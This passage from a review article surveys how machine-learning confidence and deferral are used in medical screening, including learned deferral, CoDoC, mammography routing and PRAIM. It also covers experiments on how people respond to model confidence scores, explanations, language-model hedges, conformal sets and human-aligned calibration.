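where $m$ is 1 if the doctor diagnosed the training image correctly and 0 otherwise. Let $p_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an image, and let $r$ be the probability that the doctor gets such an image right. The average loss is then lowest at

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{1 + r}, \qquad q_d = \frac{r}{1 + r},$$

so an ideal network defers whenever $r$ is greater than the largest $p_k$. In the referral example, the network was right on 70% of the 200 difficult images. If that were its chance on each of them, the ideal network would defer to doctors who are right 85% of the time and keep the images if the doctors were right only 60% of the time.

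*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two systems that learn when to defer with five uncertainty signals on glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye. About 3% of the 101,442 retinal images showed glaucoma. At low deferral rates, the learned systems deferred images that they would have misclassified, but performance got worse once one system deferred more than about 15% of the images and the other more than about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them. Small changes in the cost setting also greatly changed how many images were deferred, which would make it hard for a clinic to plan its doctors' time.

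Accuracy on the retained images rose as plain softmax, a Bayesian network and SWAG, which samples weights near one solution, deferred more images. Dropout did worst among the uncertainty signals, and accuracy fell as it deferred more, the opposite of what Leibig and colleagues had found. One difference is that Wundram and Baumgartner's network applied dropout at a single point near the output, whereas the 2017 networks applied it after every convolutional layer. SWAG also did best on blurred and noisy images. On images from a camera absent from the training data, no model classified well enough for a test of deferral to make sense.

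Both learned systems used a fixed penalty for deferral in place of doctors' answers, so these results do not show that modeling the doctor is useless. If $m$ in the formula above is a constant such as 0.8, an ideal network defers whenever its highest class probability is below 0.8, which is Chow's rule. In theory, the extra training could at best have reproduced a confidence threshold.

Learned deferral can also use an uncertainty signal as an input. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tried this on chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs. Adding the signal reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with the same F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

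### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy a diagnostic network that they cannot retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at Google and DeepMind, adapted learned deferral to this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. Their system, CoDoC, needs only the network's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case, and it never uses the image.

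1. The developer chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found) and gives specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) the weight $1-\lambda$.
2. From the past cases, the software estimates how the scores are distributed in four groups, the diseased and the healthy patients whom the doctor called diseased, and the diseased and the healthy patients whom the doctor called healthy.
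3. For each possible score, it compares the doctor's contribution to the weighted total with the network's.
4. It defers new cases whose scores lie where the doctor contributes more.

For a score $z$ at which the network would call the patient healthy, deferral is better if

$$\lambda f_1(z) > (1 - \lambda) f_0(z).$$

Here $f_1(z)$ is the share of all diseased patients who have score $z$ and whom the doctor recognises as diseased, and $f_0(z)$ is the share of all healthy patients who have score $z$ and whom the doctor wrongly calls diseased. Suppose sensitivity and specificity count equally, and a narrow range of scores covers 3% of the diseased patients, all recognised by the doctor, and 1% of the healthy ones, all wrongly called diseased. CoDoC then defers to the doctor for scores in that range. It estimates $f_1$ and $f_0$ as smoothed curves rather than raw counts. Dvijotham and colleagues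 found that this beat a direct search for the best thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases, but made little difference with large collections.

The main tests used mammograms (breast X-rays) from Britain and the United States, and chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Setting | CoDoC | Doctors alone | Network alone |
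|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferral to one reader | 72.6%, 91.8% | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| UK mammograms, deferral to double reading | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| US mammograms, population new to the network | 56.9%, 87.5% | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% |
| US mammograms, a different network | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis, one of five commercial networks | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% |

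The British test set had 25,856 women, of whom 414 developed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers normally judge each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7 at about the same sensitivity. It reportedly reduced false positives by 25%, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The test set for the fourth row had only about 30 cancers, so the ten-point rise in sensitivity over the network alone is a difference of three women.

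CoDoC improved three of the five tuberculosis networks but not the two best. To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted them directly to the test cases. This brought almost no improvement, even though fitting to the test cases favors the rule. The radiologists performed worse than these two networks, and the score did not identify the cases where the radiologists would have done better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a referral system.

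The researchers tuned CoDoC on local cases from the new American population, and as few as 40 were enough to improve on both the network and the doctors. The results also held for readers whose opinions were not in the tuning data. All of this evidence is retrospective. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe the research as "purely theoretical" because it used historical records and took place outside clinics. The calculation assumes that a doctor would give the same opinion on a case whether it was deferred or part of an ordinary workload. Doctors who know that they receive only the difficult cases might read them more carefully, or recall more women.

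### Routing in screening programmes

The eye studies are also retrospective. They used stored images, and no doctor received the ones marked for referral. Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the use of certainty signals in healthcare was still limited. Breast screening offers evidence closer to practice.

Verboom and colleagues tested a routing rule on 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The network decided whether to recall a woman only when its prediction was confident, and two radiologists read the other mammograms. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that this reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% with similar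 rates of recall and cancer detection. This study was also retrospective. Verboom told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that "we're not there yet" on sending women home without a radiologist's reading, and that further research should ideally include a prospective trial.

PRAIM, a prospective study in the German screening programme, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study's software used a network's confident predictions to tag clearly unsuspicious mammograms as normal and to alert radiologists if they had dismissed one that the network rated highly suspicious. Mammograms in between went to the radiologists without a label. Christian Leibig, who led the 2017 eye study, co-wrote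 the paper, which also lists Vara, the company that makes the software, as an affiliation.

With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women in the software group. But radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so Eisemann and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between the groups. This provides weaker evidence than random assignment would.

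PRAIM also did not fully test referral, because radiologists still read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the 56.7% that the network tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15% lower. In the software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the network had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about 7 in the group as a whole.

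### Confident mistakes and who bears them

Automatic reading would have wrongly cleared those 20 women. Across both groups, the network labeled 45 of the 2,881 cancers found at screening (1.6%) as normal. That count excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed. Healthcare in Europe shows the one cancer found at screening that the routing rule in the Dutch study would have missed, in a 52-year-old woman.

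The overall error rate can fall while the error rate for one group of patients stays high. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example show a rare form of the disease, and that the network gets 30 of these wrong, along with 70 of the other 900. The clinic refers 10 of the rare-form images, including 2 errors, and 190 of the others, including 58 errors. Among the retained images, the overall error rate falls from 10% to 5%. It rises from 30% to 31% for the rare form and falls from 7.8% to 1.7% for the others.

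In a second test, Band and colleagues trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Referral worked on average, and the dropout network reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the images. But the plain, variational and rank-1 networks gave low uncertainty to many of their errors, including missed cases of severe disease. The variational network had performed best on the Indian images, so its success under one kind of change did not carry over to another.

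CoDoC's benefits were spread more evenly. In the British data, it improved on both the network and the reader in sensitivity, specificity or both for nearly all age and breast-density groups. The exception was women over 70, for whom the network alone had much lower specificity than the reader. The network's scores for these women fell more often in the range where doctors were better, so CoDoC deferred more of their cases to doctors, although it had no information about age. This recovered much of the loss, but CoDoC did not surpass the reader. Like other post-hoc signals, CoDoC cannot detect errors that have the same scores as correct results.

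In PRAIM, the estimated increase in cancer detection ranged from 12% to 23% across groups by age, breast density and screening round. Even in a study this large, the margins of error included the possibility of no improvement for women aged 50 to 59, women with dense breasts and women at their first screening. Detecting a difference in confident mistakes would take far more women, because the software group had only 20 known cases across all subgroups.

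## Experiments on people who are shown a model's confidence

Referral software applies its threshold to every case, but many other systems show a person each prediction with its confidence and leave the decision to them. That person may overlook the number, misread it or trust it too much. Researchers test for this by showing the confidence to only some participants, or by showing different versions of it to different participants.

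### Confidence scores and income predictions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and showed beside each one the share of people with the same value who earned more than $50,000.

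1. Participants practised on 20 profiles and saw the right answers.
2. For each of 40 further profiles, they first made their own prediction.
3. They then saw some information about the model's prediction, which depended on their condition.
4. They chose between their own prediction and the model's, and learned which had been right. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

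The experiment varied three things, giving eight conditions with nine people each. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right about similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to delegate without seeing it. Half worked with a model that lacked marital status, and these participants knew they had information the model didn't. The confidence scores were well calibrated, and the 40 profiles were spread evenly over confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

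Participants who were not shown the model's confidence followed the model about equally often at every confidence level. As intended, those who were shown it followed the model clearly more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when the prediction was hidden.

The accuracy of the final answers did not differ significantly between people who saw the model's confidence scores and people who did not. Participants were right on 65% of the profiles on their own, and the model was right on 75%. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain. But Zhang and colleagues had expected people to outperform the model at least where it was unsure, and they found no sign of this.

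### When people and models find the same cases hard

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between human and model errors. Profiles that were difficult for the model were also difficult for the participants, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When the model was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers.

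In an invented example with the same overall accuracies, the model is confident on 50 of 100 profiles and unsure on the other 50.

| Who decides | Right when model is confident | Right when model is unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Model | 48 | 27 | 75 |
| Model when confident, person when unsure | 48 | 25 | 73 |

A person who responds to the confidence exactly as advised gets 73 right, two fewer than someone who always copies the model. If the person had knowledge that the model lacked and could get 35 of the 50 unsure cases right, they would get 83 right in total by following the same advice. As with automatic referral, the gain depends on the person doing better than the model on the unsure cases.

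Marital status was meant to give some participants such an advantage, but it made no significant difference. Although it was the most important attribute, the model was nearly as accurate without it on ordinary test data (83%, compared with 84% with it). The other attributes evidently carried most of the same information, so the participants had little to add.

### Explanations added to confidence

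Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an explanation of the model's reasoning helps people judge if an uncertain prediction is right. Instead of a confidence score, nine more participants saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. They followed the model about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, and their accuracy did not improve.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test with 1,626 online workers. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT. Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation,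 such as highlighted words in the review. Each condition had about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's recommendation and confidence they reached 89%, better than either the person or the model alone, and with an explanation of the recommended answer they reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more inclined to accept it, which lowered their accuracy when it was wrong.

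Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that varied with confidence. When the model was confident, the display showed reasons for its answer only, and when it was less confident, the display also showed reasons for the alternative. The less confident half of the reviews contained seven of the model's eight errors, so low confidence was a good indicator of error. People agreed with the model less often on uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy stayed the same, evidently because they still had to find the right answer themselves when they doubted a recommendation.

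No group saw the model's recommendation without its confidence, so the experiment does not show that confidence caused the improvement over working alone. It does support Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Assistance helped less with the book reviews than with the other two tasks, and the book reviews had few examples that people found hard but the model got right.

### Confidence against experience

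Users of a deployed model also learn from its record. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested how people combine that record with the model's confidence. They asked 1,224 online workers to predict whether speed-dating participants wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made 40 predictions with a model's help and, after the first 20, learned how many the model had got right.

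The researchers varied the model's confidence scores (all below 80% or all above), the accuracy it had supposedly achieved in earlier tests (60% or 90%), and its accuracy on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%). During the last 20 cases, every group saw the same predictions, of which 16 were right. The table shows how the higher value of each factor affected four measures during these last cases. It expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

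| Measure | Confidence | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy on first 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

High confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it did not make them follow the model more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact but confidence as an estimate. Alternatively, people may follow a prediction only if their belief in it passes some threshold, so a modest change in belief may not change their decision.

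This result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues less than it seems to. Their participants saw both high and low scores and could use the difference to decide which predictions to rely on. In the speed-dating experiment, each person saw only high scores or only low ones, so the comparison shows whether confidence raises reliance in general, not whether people rely more on the predictions with higher scores. People's strong response to experience is still a concern, because 20 cases are a small sample. If a model is right 80% of the time, its observed accuracy over 20 cases has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so luck alone could make it look much better or worse than it is.

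### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Rechkemmer and Yin's four measures gave different results because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or express trust in it and then ignore its advice. Measuring trust or reliance doesn't show whether the person followed the right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers still define it in different ways.

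A common approach looks only at cases in which the person's first answer differed from the model's:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to wrong advice}}{\text{all wrong advice}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{refusals of right advice}}{\text{all right advice}}$$

Suppose two people each disagree with a model on 40 two-choice questions, and the model is right on 25 of them. Both switch to the model's answer 20 times, but one switches almost blindly and the other selectively.

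| Person | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselective | 10 of 25 | 10 of 15 | 67% | 60% | 15 |
| Selective | 18 of 25 | 2 of 15 | 13% | 28% | 31 |

An experimenter who counted only how often people follow the model would see no difference between the two.

People's trust in a model still affects how they respond to its individual recommendations. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested laypeople on school science questions and doctors on diagnoses from written lists of symptoms. Participants answered 30 questions with a simulated assistant that always displayed its confidence, and they rated their trust in it after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was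 low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust influenced the doctors' decisions even though the assistant's confidence was calibrated in the medical task.

Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the display to the user's trust. The assistant gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. The method required asking people about their trust after every question, because inferring it from their behaviour was not accurate enough.

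### Confidence that is too high or too low

Most of the experiments above used roughly correct confidence scores, but others varied the quality of the scores. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people gained less accuracy from an overconfident model than from a well-calibrated one. The statistical analysis attributed the loss to misuse (accepting wrong advice). An underconfident model caused losses through disuse (rejecting right advice). Each effect reduced the gain by about 6.2, apparently in percentage points.

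*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* reports a similar result from 130 people who monitored a model as it sorted images. One version reported high confidence whether it was right or wrong, and the other's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Participants did better with the second version.

These results give developers a reason to correct a network's confidence before displaying it. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence in automatic referral, but it is less safe when a person reads the score, because a low score may lead them to reject correct advice.

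### Sets of possible answers

A display can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers, as conformal prediction sets do. The user then learns that the prediction is uncertain and which answers the model rates as plausible.

In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) gave people either conformal sets or fixed-size sets guaranteed to contain the right answer just as often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Because both groups received sets, the difference suggests that varying the size of the set with the model's uncertainty is useful. It does not show how conformal sets compare with a single label and a confidence score.

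A short list of possible answers may avoid part of the problem in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people doubted the model but did not find better answers, because it gives the person fewer options to consider. With only two classes, however, a list that contains both does not narrow the choice.

### Hedges in the answers of language models

A language model can express uncertainty in the wording of its answer. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* with 404 people who answered medical questions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that answers beginning "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Kim and colleagues reported that the first-person wording also made people more accurate, but Poelitz and colleagues, in a later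 paper discussed below, summarise the experiment as showing no improvement.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual, unhedged explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers judged accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence therefore contained useful information about its reliability that its usual wording left out.

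Villavicencio and colleagues examined where in an answer the uncertainty should appear. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. The participants had at least an undergraduate degree but did not work in medicine, and they could follow links or search the web before accepting or rejecting an answer. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw one of these displays:

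- **Output level:** a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer.
- **Relation level:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.
- **Token level:** red highlighting on the words to which the model had given low probability.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
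| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Output level | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relation level | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Token level | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. Highlighted words made people agree with the model about six percentage points more often, whether the model was right or wrong. The two coarser displays made people less sure of their own answers. Here too, the displays changed people's behaviour but not their stated confidence in the model, which was about the same in all four groups.

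People who saw the diagram did less checking, which could be harmful in practice. They followed links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and also searched the web less. They may have felt that the diagram made checking unnecessary. The size of this effect is unclear, because the paper also gives rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones with the diagram, which cannot average 32%.

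Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy did not improve because the questions were hard and the model was often overconfident. The highlighting used token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages that the model generated as text. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of showing more detail from the effect of using a different signal.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

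*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment that mainly examined the quality of the signal. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to place it. The person knows the target pattern but cannot see which piece the model has chosen. The researchers asked 210 people to take the describer's role, judge whether the model had placed the right piece, and say how they would respond.

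With the model's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely and added an expression of doubt to those about wrong placements. With these messages, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

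This result shows what a nearly ideal signal could achieve, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong and hedged those. In another condition, they based the same hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which separated right from wrong placements only slightly better than chance (AUROC about 0.55). Participants still responded to the hedges but made no better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good.

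To see why placement matters so much, suppose 50 of 100 placements are right, and people accept 80% of messages without a hedge and 40% of messages with one.

| Messages with hedges | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| All 50 wrong placements | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| A random half of all placements | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Random hedges make people more cautious, which prevents ten bad acceptances but causes ten bad rejections. Random hedges would do net harm if most placements were right. When the hedges are in the right places, the same people respond to them in the same way but make 20 more good decisions.

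Outside experiments, people seem to respond less to hedges. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied real conversations with language models, including 368,644 user replies to checkable claims. Users questioned or disputed the model's answer in 28.7% of these replies. When the answer contained uncertain language, users were slightly more inclined to ask for evidence or confirmation than to contradict the model, most clearly in technical help. The hedges may not have caused this difference, because the questions that models hedge on may differ from other questions. The logs also do not record whether users checked elsewhere or reached the right conclusion.

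### What each display was compared with

The experiments disagree less once one looks at what each display was compared with.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Display | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Online workers, incomes | Calibrated confidence | No confidence | No significant change in accuracy |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Educated laypeople, medical questions | Uncertainty at three levels of detail | No uncertainty | No significant change in accuracy |
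| Kim and colleagues | Online participants, medical questions | First-person hedges | No hedges | Higher accuracy |
| Bansal and colleagues | Online workers, reviews and LSAT questions | Confidence and explanation | Confidence alone | No significant change in accuracy |
| *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* | Online participants, image sorting | Better-calibrated confidence | Confidence that was always high | Better performance |
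| Cresswell and colleagues | Human subjects, classification tasks | Sets of varying size | Sets of fixed size | Higher accuracy |
| Poelitz and colleagues | 210 people, puzzle | Descriptions, with hedges on known errors | Original messages | Fewer wrong placements accepted |

Most of the gains come from comparing a better signal with a worse one. The evidence that people decide better with a signal than without one is weaker, with one positive result and two null results here. A developer who already displays a confidence score can therefore expect to gain more by correcting the score than by explaining it.

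Few of these results apply directly to experts. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Srinivasan and Thomason tested doctors, but every group saw the assistant's confidence, so their experiment does not show whether seeing it helped. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' participants, experts may have knowledge that the model lacks.

### Confidence aligned with the user's own judgement

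Even a calibrated score can be hard to use if the user has information of their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that with some calibrated scores, the best policy would require a user to trust a prediction with a lower score more than one with a higher score. This conflicts with people's natural assumption that a higher score calls for more trust.

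Suppose a model gives each patient either a 40% or a 60% chance of having a disease, and a doctor forms an independent opinion. The table shows how many patients in each group have the disease.

| Doctor's opinion | Model shows 40% | Model shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects the disease | 85% | 65% |
| Does not suspect it | 10% | 40% |

The doctor suspects the disease in 40% of the patients with the lower score and 80% of those with the higher one. The model is then perfectly calibrated, because 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 10% = 40%, and 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%. If treatment is worthwhile above a 75% chance of disease, the doctor should treat suspected patients when the model shows 40% but not when it shows 60%, a rule that hardly any doctor would discover from experience.

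Human-aligned calibration rules out such reversals. With $b$ for the model's score, $h$ for the user's own confidence that the disease is present, and $Y = 1$ for patients who have it, the requirement is roughly that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid b, h) \text{ does not fall when } b \text{ or } h \text{ rises.}$$

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that an optimal policy then exists in which a higher score always calls for at least as much trust as a lower one. One way to meet the requirement is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the display would show 85% and 65% for the patients whom the doctor suspects of having the disease, and 10% and 40% for the others. The doctor could then treat everyone above 75%. The researchers also tested the idea on data from four tasks in which a classifier had advised people, and the results suggested that better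 alignment may lead to better decisions.

To apply this, a developer needs past cases that include both the user's opinion and the right answer, much as the CoDoC referral system needs the doctor's opinion on past cases. The display can appear only after the user has formed an opinion, and the correction may have to differ between users. Alignment makes a good policy easier to find, but it would not have given the participants in the income experiment the knowledge they lacked.
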